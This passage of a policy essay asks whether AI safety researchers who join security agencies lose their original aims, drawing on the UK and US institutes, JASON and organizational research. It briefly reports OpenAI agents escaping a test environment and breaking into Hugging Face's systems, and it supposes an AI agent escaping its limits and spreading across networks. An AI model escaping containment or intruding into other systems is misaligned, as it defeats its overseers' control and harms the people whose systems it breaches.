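Britain's institute grew out of a government taskforce in 2023 and was larger from the start, with around £100 million and dozens of researchers. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications and not work on bias or freedom of speech.

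UK AISI kept publishing after it was renamed. On 26 October 2026, it posted two studies, one of which tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. The institute also kept working on loss of control. After the renaming, it announced more than £15 million, some of it from outside partners, for research on alignment and on controlling AI systems, according to posts by its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving.

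Both governments replaced "safety" in the names of their AI bodies with tougher-sounding terms. A year and a half later, one body was publishing and the other was not. A change of name is therefore poor evidence of how a body's work has changed, and even poorer evidence of what its staff believe.

### What Irving wrote before and after

Irving wrote about the job near the beginning and again when he left, which allows a before-and-after comparison. He had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British institute in April 2024. That October, he gave two reasons for the move in *Why I joined AISI*: safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and too few technical people were helping governments and companies coordinate. He thought that competition made companies put speed ahead of caution, but that a race was "not inevitable".

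About two years later he announced that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit to work on alignment. In his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that his reasons for joining "continue to hold". His time had shifted from about 80 percent narrow technical work to about 80 percent advising research teams across the institute, with a focus on catastrophic risk. Neither essay mentions China or any other rival state. In August 2026, after he had left, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast asked him when the right time to slow AI development would be. He answered "Now", though he thought it would be hard for one company or country to do alone.

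Irving hardly changed in the three ways Ruth's colleagues complained about, but he did change his mind about where safety research should happen. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research worth doing had to happen inside AI companies, which have the best access to advanced models. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames the "AI lab blinders" he had at the time. He thinks companies tend to work on a narrow set of strategies, partly because of culture and groupthink.

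This is an insider's testimony that an employer had shaped his judgment, but the employer was a company, and he saw the effect only after moving to another organization. If people usually notice this only after leaving, his account of how government affected him would be more informative in 2030 than in an essay written as he left. He also had reasons to be kind to the institute, since he still advises it and was recruiting for it.

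Christiano has published much less about his time in government. In 2023, the year before he joined, he wrote in a blog post that he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He was still a senior adviser at CAISI when the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. In the foundation's announcement, he said that "alignment remains a difficult technical problem" and that the board's safety committee mattered more than ever. This fits his earlier views, but it is a brief remark in a press release and doesn't show whether he now worries more about an AI accident or about China taking the lead in AI.

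Neither man is a good stand-in for Ruth. Both were famous in their field and could easily find other work, so they risked less by keeping an unpopular opinion. They also joined bodies whose official purpose was AI safety, so they fitted in without changing. Someone who goes from a safety nonprofit to a defense or intelligence post faces more pressure to change. She will also find it harder to publish the second half of the comparison, because reviewers have to clear it first.

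### Whether safety people brought the arms race with them

The critics considered so far fear that security agencies will corrupt safety researchers. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think much of the damage is instead done to national security. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering, stripped it of its meaning, and used it to help bring unreliable systems into the military.

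Khlaaf and Myers West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and Manhattan Project veteran who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should only estimate how likely a system is to kill people, and society should decide how many deaths to accept in return for the benefits. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. No society has set such a limit for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that technologists have made that decision themselves, citing a race with China and speculative disasters as reasons for haste.

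One of their examples is the safety case, the first thing Irving worked on at the British institute. In traditional engineering, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now apply the term to broad claims about a model, such as that it will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining such a catastrophe or saying what probability of one would be acceptable. They also criticize the British institute and a Pentagon task force for testing what models can do in general. An aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they see no reason to treat a military AI system differently.

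The standards they defend are demanding. They cite a scale on which a safety function at the lowest level may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01 percent. None of the forty attacks by Ruth's team broke the model's safeguards, but that would still happen about one time in twenty if the true failure rate were 7 percent. The result therefore barely qualifies the safeguards for the lowest level. Showing with the same confidence that the safeguards fail less than 0.01 percent of the time would take about 30,000 attacks without a failure. Even that wouldn't cover an attacker who invents a method the testers never tried.

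If Khlaaf and Myers West are right, Ruth may have arrived with some of the habits her friends later blame on the agency, and the military's own safety engineers might be the people most likely to improve her standards. Their work usefully corrects the assumption that safety researchers are always the cautious party. But Khlaaf and Myers West studied documents and public arguments, not people's careers, and they put those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up in much the same camp. Irving doesn't fit that grouping well, since he believes in the disasters they call speculative and wants to slow down because of them. Such disasters also became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

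### Whether a security label protects the work

People who accept the security label reply that it keeps safety work alive under governments that would otherwise close it down. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". The US AI Safety Institute was in obvious danger after that. Four months later it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it kept most of its tasks. Britain's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute, gave new money to research on loss of control. Some people make a similar argument about the latest American arrangement, telling the Associated Press that working closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding.

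The American record since June 2026 suggests that calling AI safety a national security matter has drawbacks. Once officials agreed that testing models was national security work, the NSA had a stronger claim to it than a standards agency did. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations, but the order gave the NSA the central role. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter favors executive discretion and secrecy. He thought it also pushed aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

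The security label probably helped the American institute survive 2025 and then helped other agencies take over its most important work. Nobody tried defending the word "safety", so it is impossible to say whether the institute would have done better that way. The British case shows that an institute can have a security label and still publish openly when ministers want both.

### Other explanations for the shift

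Orders from elected leaders explain most of what happened to the American institute. The president renamed it, his appointees ordered the pause in publishing, and the center's latest name followed his September order on the term "super intelligence". None of this required the staff to change their minds. Removing Burns was also a form of selection, since it kept out someone who had worked for a company known for its safety research.

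People who never worked for an agency have also shifted toward rivalry with China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the best American ones, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded by calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* gave competition from China as one reason for the new American policy. Naomi may well have become more worried about China that winter without any agency's influence.

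Her assignment may also matter. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA planned to reorganize starting in October 2026 and to set up new centers for AI and for China. An AI tester who moves to the China center will talk about China because that is her job. Her friends would have to find out whether she also brings up China on questions outside her job.

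Some recruits surely held security-minded views before they joined. Christiano accepted a job that concerned national security from the start. But many others begin with different views. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, observed in his newsletter *Import AI 410* that a lot of people go into AI policy because they believe badly managed AI could end the world. A recruit who joins with that belief and later makes China the main concern has changed. Irving's account shows how departures can produce a similar pattern. Asked why AI companies are more optimistic than he is about alignment, he suggested "evaporative cooling", meaning that doubters leave and confident people remain. He traced his own doubts to arguments he had with Amodei at OpenAI around 2018, long before he worked for a government.

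### How much people drift elsewhere

Recruits might also have lost some of their sense of purpose in any job. Effective altruists, who try to use their money and careers to do the most good, have worried about this for years. In 2018 Joey Savoie, who helps to start charities, estimated that more than half of about forty people he had known in the movement had drifted away within five years. The count was rough, and it measured involvement, so a person who stopped donating after having children might count as having drifted. Even so, if half of a group of safety-motivated recruits had lost interest after five years at an intelligence agency, that might be no worse than the rate among idealists who never worked at one.

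AI companies provide another comparison, since they have intense competition and no security clearances. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI development an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan drew from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but managers grew more comfortable with the damage each time the shuttle returned safely. By the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers who wanted to wait for warmer weather had to prove that flying was unsafe, whereas earlier the burden had been to prove that it was safe. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, and it can happen without anyone intending to do wrong.

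Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies: pressure to release products, false comfort from past releases, warnings that don't reach the people in charge, and weak outside oversight. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI in 2024 and criticized its approach to safety. The three were still objecting when they left, so they are evidence about the company's standards, not their own. These examples also leave out any colleagues who had come to accept the lower standards, since they would have had no reason to resign.

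The paper is a conceptual argument, and Barkett and colleagues admit that the departures and the companies' repeated revisions of their safety policies would also occur if the companies were learning. They propose looking at what prompts the revisions. A company that is learning should revise its rules after new information about safety, while one that is normalizing risk should loosen them after a competitor does something.

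The same test can be applied to the American center. Its 2025 renaming followed an election, and the pause in publishing followed an executive order. Neither followed a discovery that published tests were doing harm. The test is harder to apply to Ruth, because a rival's announcement can contain new information about the danger.

### A study that could answer the question

To learn how agencies affect recruits, researchers would have to question applicants before they start work and again one, three and five years later, including everyone who has left. They could compare those who joined with applicants whose clearances the government delayed or refused. Both groups wanted the job, so they are more alike than insiders and the general public.

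The questions would have to distinguish the three changes that worried Ruth's colleagues, and staff would need to be able to answer without revealing secrets.

| Outlook | What to ask | What would suggest a change |
|---|---|---|
| Threat perception | Divide 100 points among several AI dangers, then explain any difference from last time | Points move to rival states, and the person can't name a kind of evidence behind it |
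| Secrecy | Decide whether to publish each of ten invented test results | She withholds results that would help no attacker |
| Adversary focus | Write a paragraph on a proposed pause in training | A rival state comes first, also when the proposal has little to do with one |

Suppose people who join an agency rate rival states at 30 points before entry and 45 after three years, while applicants still waiting for clearance go from 25 to 35. The joiners' ratings rose by 15 points and the applicants' by 10, so at most 5 points of the joiners' increase would be due to the agency.

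Even those 5 points would be doubtful, because the government does not refuse clearances at random. Vetting tends to hold up applicants with foreign ties, who may react differently to bad news about China. Rejected applicants may also resent the government's decision and say so in their answers. Applicants held up by a backlog make a better comparison, but most eventually get their clearance or take another job, so few would be left by the third year. Waiting can also change people. A candidate who hopes for a clearance may stop signing open letters and visiting colleagues abroad, and after a year she could resemble the insiders she is being compared with. The study would then miss part of the agency's effect.

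The other difficulty is sample size. By a standard rule of thumb, a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group, where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a moderate effect of 0.5 requires 64 people in each group. Detecting an effect as small as the one Jackson found in German conscripts, about 0.11, requires more than 1,300. Surveying recruits before they join would reduce these numbers, perhaps by half if people's views are fairly stable, but some recruits will stop replying. The American institute had about a dozen staff in 2024, so researchers would have to pool recruits from several agencies, and probably several countries, to detect even a moderate effect.

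## Whether drift can be limited

Nobody seems to have tested a way of keeping recruits to their purpose inside a secret agency. Ruth, her employer, and a funder who wants people like her in government can still take precautions, but each precaution works against a particular kind of drift. For example, a written record of her views may help Ruth if she has forgotten what she used to think, but not if she remembers and has stopped saying it.

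### Writing things down before entry

The easiest precaution is for Ruth to write a page or two before she joins, using only public information. She ranks the dangers of AI, says what she hopes to achieve in the job and lists the kinds of evidence that would change her mind. Then she gives Naomi a copy.

The record guards against faulty memory. In *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986), the political scientist Gregory Markus compared opinions that Americans had given in 1973 with what the same people remembered in 1982. Their memories tended to be closer to their 1982 opinions than to what they had said in 1973. If Ruth is like them, she may feel at thirty-six that she always ranked a Chinese lead first. She could see from the record that she hadn't, but not which ranking was right. The list of evidence is more useful than the ranking, because Naomi can use it to ask whether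 Ruth learned the sort of thing she had said would persuade her. Writing the record takes an afternoon and might make Ruth more stubborn, since people don't like to abandon a view they have put in writing.

Ruth can also decide in advance what would make her resign, which is meant to interrupt momentum and the effectiveness trap. Joseph Rotblat in effect had such a condition when he left Los Alamos, and Robert Wilson apparently had none. In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of plans in the form "if this happens, I will do that". The plans helped people do what they intended, by about 0.65 standard deviations on average, but the participants had goals like exercising more, and none had to give up a career.

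A condition for leaving is useless if Ruth can reinterpret it. If she promises to leave when the agency stops caring about accidents, she will decide every year that it still cares a little. She could promise instead to leave after three years if her tests have not delayed or changed the use of any model. Without a date, she could keep putting off her departure, just as Thomson's officials could always save an objection for next month. But with one, she might leave just before people start listening to her.

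### The threat to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains why such a condition can also give Ruth influence while she stays. When an organization is going wrong, people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. But managers listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who might leave.

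Suppose Ruth wants a human to approve each step when an AI agent searches foreign networks. If she resigns because the agency refuses, her section chief may wait a year for a replacement's clearance and will have to explain to his superiors why his best tester left. He may prefer to accept a rule that delays each search by a day. But he has to believe she would leave, and he will believe it more readily if she has savings and an offer from a university than if she has just bought a house near the office.

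Once Ruth has left, she can no longer use the threat of leaving. Hirschman observed that the parents who care most about a declining public school may be the first to choose a private one, and the school then loses the people most likely to complain. Drawing on Thomson's account of Vietnam, he also argued that an official who accepts the role of house dissenter loses his strongest means of influence, the threat to resign, because everyone knows he will stay. As the policy gets worse, the official feels more strongly that he must stay to prevent something even worse.

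Officials seldom resign in protest. The Intercept's *Should officials resign when the government goes crazy* (2017) cites a 1975 study that found only 34 resignations with a public protest among high-level American officials between 1900 and 1970. Only one of those officials later returned to an equal or higher post. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1993) described the safer custom, in which an official exchanges friendly letters with his superior, never mentions his dissent and leaves open the possibility of returning.

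Marshall Harris, who joined the State Department in 1985, told The Intercept that a lecturer on his orientation course described a diplomat who had resigned on principle, couldn't find other work and ended up pumping gas in Virginia. Harris resigned anyway in 1993, one of four officials who quit over American policy in Bosnia. The four received a lot of publicity, but in 2017, looking back, they generally advised unhappy officials to stay as long as they could. One of them, George Kenney, thought that only someone quite senior would get noticed for resigning.

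Hirschman came to think he had underrated complaint. In a later essay with the same main title, he wrote that he had treated leaving as generally effortless and speaking up as hard, until the protests over the 1970 invasion of Cambodia reminded him that this doesn't always hold. People with nowhere else to go may fight harder. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, makes a similar case against scholars who think power comes only from being able to leave easily.

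This is less encouraging for Ruth than for a party activist or a parent, because an agency can withdraw her clearance, while a party can't easily expel its activists. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* adds that people who appear loyal may simply be powerless, so her silence wouldn't show that she agreed. A funder could make her threat to leave more credible by offering fellowships to people who have left government. The drawback, besides the expense, is that some recruits would leave over a bad month.

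### People who can disagree with her

Regular contact with outsiders is meant to counter Ruth's identification with her team. Kelman's experiment and Bell's comparison of West Point with ROTC suggest that a life outside the agency would slow the process, though neither study tested it as a remedy. Ruth might meet Naomi every month to argue about a new public paper on AI failures. The meetings would take up time when she is tired, and they would not correct anything she had concluded from secret files.

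Joining an agency with like-minded colleagues could make it easier to disagree at work. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but made only about a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room answered correctly.

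China's intentions are harder to judge than the length of a line, however, and allies don't always help. Three outsiders sat on the American Psychological Association's task force on interrogation, and all three accepted its report. A group of safety researchers can also drift together, as the scientists at Los Alamos did, and then each will find the others' agreement reassuring. Their colleagues may also treat them as a faction and stop distinguishing between their opinions.

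A separate reporting line limits the section chief's power over what his superiors read. If he keeps moving the material on accidents to an annex, Ruth could send her findings directly to the agency's chief scientist, who would also help decide her promotion. Michael Gelles's objections at Guantanamo had some effect because his director took them to the Navy's chief lawyer. But the line's value depends on who receives the reports, and colleagues may avoid showing early plans to a person who reports elsewhere, which is the problem Schlanger described in Offices of Goodness.

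### The JASON scientists

People can also resist absorption by never joining completely. About twenty American physicists, mostly theorists, founded the advisory group JASON in 1960. In *JASON past, present, and future*, Finkbeiner (2011) described its members as mostly leading academics with top secret clearances who spend six weeks each summer answering technical questions for government agencies. For the rest of the year they have their own laboratories, students and salaries. They could earn perhaps ten times as much by advising industry, so few of them probably need the government's money.

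JASON also chooses its own members. Around 2001 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, told it to admit three particular people. DARPA provided nearly half of JASON's budget and handled the contracts for the rest, but the scientists refused because they thought the three fell short of their standards. DARPA ended the relationship. A whole group had carried out Hirschman's threat, and doing so nearly closed JASON. It survived because the defense secretary's office asked another Pentagon office to look into the matter, and the second office found new money.

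JASON's independence therefore still depends on having supporters in government. In 2019 Pentagon officials tried to let its contract lapse, and Congress directed the department to reach a new arrangement, the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported. According to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, the Pentagon was again looking for an organization to manage the group in May 2026, because the current contract would expire on 27 August. The group then had about 70 members.

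Advisers the Pentagon picks have less protection. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, dismissed the entire Defense Policy Board in April 2025. La Opinión's *El Pentágono, luego de un año, anuncia una nueva Junta de Política* (2026) reported that the board's 15 new members include the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has stakes in OpenAI and several defense contractors. Emil Michael, now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has merged two other outside boards into one, according to *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board* (Edwards, 2026).

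JASON has restrained some programs. The army wanted an electric gun that would fire projectiles along metal rails. JASON found that the gun could outperform ordinary artillery but that making it small enough for a tank "would require too many miracles", and the Pentagon canceled the program. Later, the George W. Bush administration wanted a new nuclear weapon, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. JASON found significant uncertainties in the design, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Finkbeiner credits one of the group's studies with helping to end the project. She warns that JASON's influence is hard to judge, because most of its reports go into classified programs and it doesn't formally track what happens to them.

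### Whether JASON was absorbed too

The strongest charge against JASON concerns the summer of 1966. That spring the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official say that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Appalled, Dyson and three other members wrote a study of what would happen. They concluded that nuclear weapons had few plausible targets there and that American forces were far more vulnerable to them than the enemy was. They wrote that the political effects "would be uniformly bad and could be catastrophic", as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*.

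One of the four, Steven Weinberg, later wrote in *What is JASON?* that they left ethics out on purpose, because moral arguments would have made readers doubt their impartiality. He admits that they expected their conclusions from the start and that he would not have helped otherwise. Like Cohn, he wrote in the experts' terms, but he seems to have remembered throughout why he was doing it. It may have helped that he was there for a summer, while Cohn stayed a year.

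Weinberg never learned whether the JASON report had any effect. In *An Insider's Account*, Deitchman offers some evidence that it did. After working with JASON that summer, he returned to the Pentagon in the fall and heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons in the war. His interviewer pointed out that commanders again considered using them in February 1968, when North Vietnamese troops surrounded the base at Khe Sanh, so any pause the report brought about lasted less than two years. A former presidential science adviser told The Harvard Crimson that a general's remark about Khe Sanh had alarmed him and two colleagues enough that they drafted a telegram to former president Eisenhower.

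In the same summer, other JASON members helped design a new weapons system. They had reported that bombing North Vietnam had no measurable direct effect on its ability to fight in the South, and Deitchman recalled that they hoped to find a way out of the bombing. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had asked about a barrier across the enemy's supply routes, so they designed one. Aircraft would scatter mines and acoustic sensors over the trails, patrol planes would listen for troops and trucks, and other aircraft would then bomb them.

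The plan called for 20 million small mines a month and would cost about $800 million a year. The scientists expected the North Vietnamese to find ways around each version, so they proposed to keep improving the plan. Deitchman remembered telling McNamara that the plan had about one chance in twenty of succeeding. McNamara decided to try it, and the bombing of the North continued until 1968.

In *Science Against the People*, Brown, Brown and colleagues (1972) accused JASON of making the war in Indochina easier to continue, because automated warfare could devastate the region with few American deaths. When young scientists in Paris asked the physicist Murray Gell-Mann about his work for the group, he said he was not free to answer. He was still bound by secrecy even though he was a professor, so his critics could not find out whether they were wrong about him.

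The barrier suggests that these scientists had accepted McNamara's framing of the problem. They could tell him that bombing didn't work, but then felt they should offer an alternative that might. JASON's rule against advising on policy makes its technical judgments easier to trust, but it also discourages members from saying that no version of a program is worth having. Ruth would face the same limit if she served as a part-time tester and wanted the agency to stop building a model.

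But JASON probably did not change its members' aims. Weinberg recalled that the group was already divided over Vietnam: some thought the best way to end the war was to win it, and others, including him, wanted nothing to do with it. Henry Kendall, one of the physicists whom Deitchman remembered sketching the barrier, also worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists (Aaserud 1986, *Henry Kendall*), which began in 1969 by urging scientists to turn away from military technology.

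Selection may also have affected JASON, since a group that chooses its own members can keep out its critics as easily as the Pentagon's favorites. Charles Schwartz, who co-wrote *Science Against the People*, worked on arms control as a junior member of JASON in the summer of 1962, and the group did not invite him back (Aaserud, 1987, *Charles Schwartz*). That source does not show that his opinions were the reason.

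### Short service in a crisis

In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI proposes a reserve corps of AI experts, something like JASON for emergencies. Most Americans who understand how advanced AI fails work outside government, and even the faster ways of hiring them routinely take three to six months. Members of the corps would already hold clearances and train together, and they would join the government for short periods when, for example, an AI agent escapes its limits and spreads across networks. They would have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

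The proposal is meant to provide speed, but it would also limit how far reservists are absorbed into an agency. They would serve as special government employees, a status for people whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. They would spend most of their time among colleagues who do no classified work, and they could return to their old jobs if they made themselves unpopular at the agency.

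But their secrecy obligations would last all year, and they would arrive when officials had the least time to listen to doubts. Many would also come from AI companies, bringing company shares and what Irving called "AI lab blinders". The institute notes that conflict-of-interest rules could require them to sell those shares, which is unattractive for a few weeks' work. A corps that assembles after something has gone wrong would also have had little say over the decisions that led to it.

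### How long to stay

A fixed term limits how long the agency can influence a recruit, and it may also prevent the exhaustion that Thomson saw in officials who worked on Vietnam. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets universities and some nonprofits lend people to federal agencies for two years, with a possible two more. Ruth's old employer could keep her job open, which would also give her a base outside the agency. But if her colleagues know she leaves in May, they can wait until June to bring up the plan she dislikes.

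A hypothetical example shows why limiting drift matters. Suppose that each year, 5 percent of the recruits who still hold their original aim lose it. After eight years, about 66 percent (0.95⁸) still hold it. If 10 percent lose it each year, about 43 percent do.

| Years of service | Still hold the aim, 5% lost each year | Still hold the aim, 10% lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 81% | 66% |
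| 8 | 66% | 43% |
| 14 | 49% | 23% |

These figures assume that recruits lose their aims at a constant rate, never recover them and never leave, and all three assumptions are doubtful. Van Maanen's police recruits lost much of their motivation within months, and if recruits lose their aims that quickly, a two-year term prevents little of the loss. Carol Cohn recovered her aims after a year among the nuclear strategists. Departures could reduce the share of remaining recruits who keep their aim. If 66 of 100 recruits keep their aim for eight years, but half of those 66 resign in frustration and nobody else does, then 33 of the 67 who remain still hold it, or about half.

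Long service brings trust and knowledge that a short term can't. When Gerald Joyce was about to take over JASON in 2011, he had been a member for 14 years, and he told Finkbeiner that it takes about that long to learn who matters and how things get done. At the invented rates, half or more of Ruth's fellow recruits would by then have lost the purpose they wanted this knowledge for. But 14 of JASON's six-week summers add up to only 84 weeks. If trust depends on how long people have known each other, and drift on how many days they spend in the building, part-time service over many years can build trust with less drift.

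The best term length for full-time recruits depends on what they do if they drift. Suppose influence grows by one unit a year and recruits who drift contribute nothing to safety. The expected benefit is then influence multiplied by the share of recruits who keep their aim. It peaks after nine or ten years at the 10 percent rate and after nineteen or twenty at 5 percent, so a two-year term would be far too short. But if recruits who drift work against safety as effectively as the others work for it, the benefit peaks after three years at the 10 percent rate and is negative by year seven. At 5 percent, it peaks after six years and is negative by year fourteen.

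The first assumption is more plausible if Ruth becomes an ordinary official, since the agency would have had one in her place anyway. The second fits better if she is still known as the safety expert, because her approval would help a bad plan in a way an ordinary official's would not.

### How the precautions look to a security officer

A foreign spy might also join with friends, keep up outside contacts and have instructions about when to leave. Security staff are right to notice such behavior, so some of these precautions against drift need changing before a recruit can use them safely.

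| Precaution | What could go wrong | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Written record | It reads like a plan to work against the agency | Public facts only, in words she would show an investigator |
| Outside contact | She talks carelessly or fails to report a foreign friend | Published papers as the only topic, and every required contact reported |
| Joining as a group | It resembles infiltration, or members share files they have no work reason to see | An open fellowship that the agency knows about |
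| Separate reporting line | She seems to go behind her chief's back | The agency sets it up before she starts |
| A funder's help with leaving | An outside interest seems to be paying her | Support for former officials in general, after legal advice |

Fixed terms cause less trouble, though managers may give the best work to people who will stay. A funder has to be careful because American law forbids outsiders from supplementing a federal employee's pay for government work.

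Conditions for resignation conflict most directly with secrecy. Suppose Ruth tells five friends that she will quit if the agency lets an AI model choose targets without human approval. If she later quits, they can infer that the agency has done this, and she will have revealed a secret. She can avoid this by making the condition about her own position, such as how often her superiors answer her written objections. She can also avoid it by telling nobody, but then nobody can hold her to the condition.

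Secretly obstructing an agency's work is better avoided altogether. Kenney told The Intercept that unhappy officials should "throw sand in the gears", but an intelligence officer who did so in secret would give her agency good reason to remove her and to distrust the next safety researcher who applied. Ruth does better to say at her interview that accidents worry her most and that she intends to keep raising them. The agency may turn her down, but then she finds out before giving up her old job.
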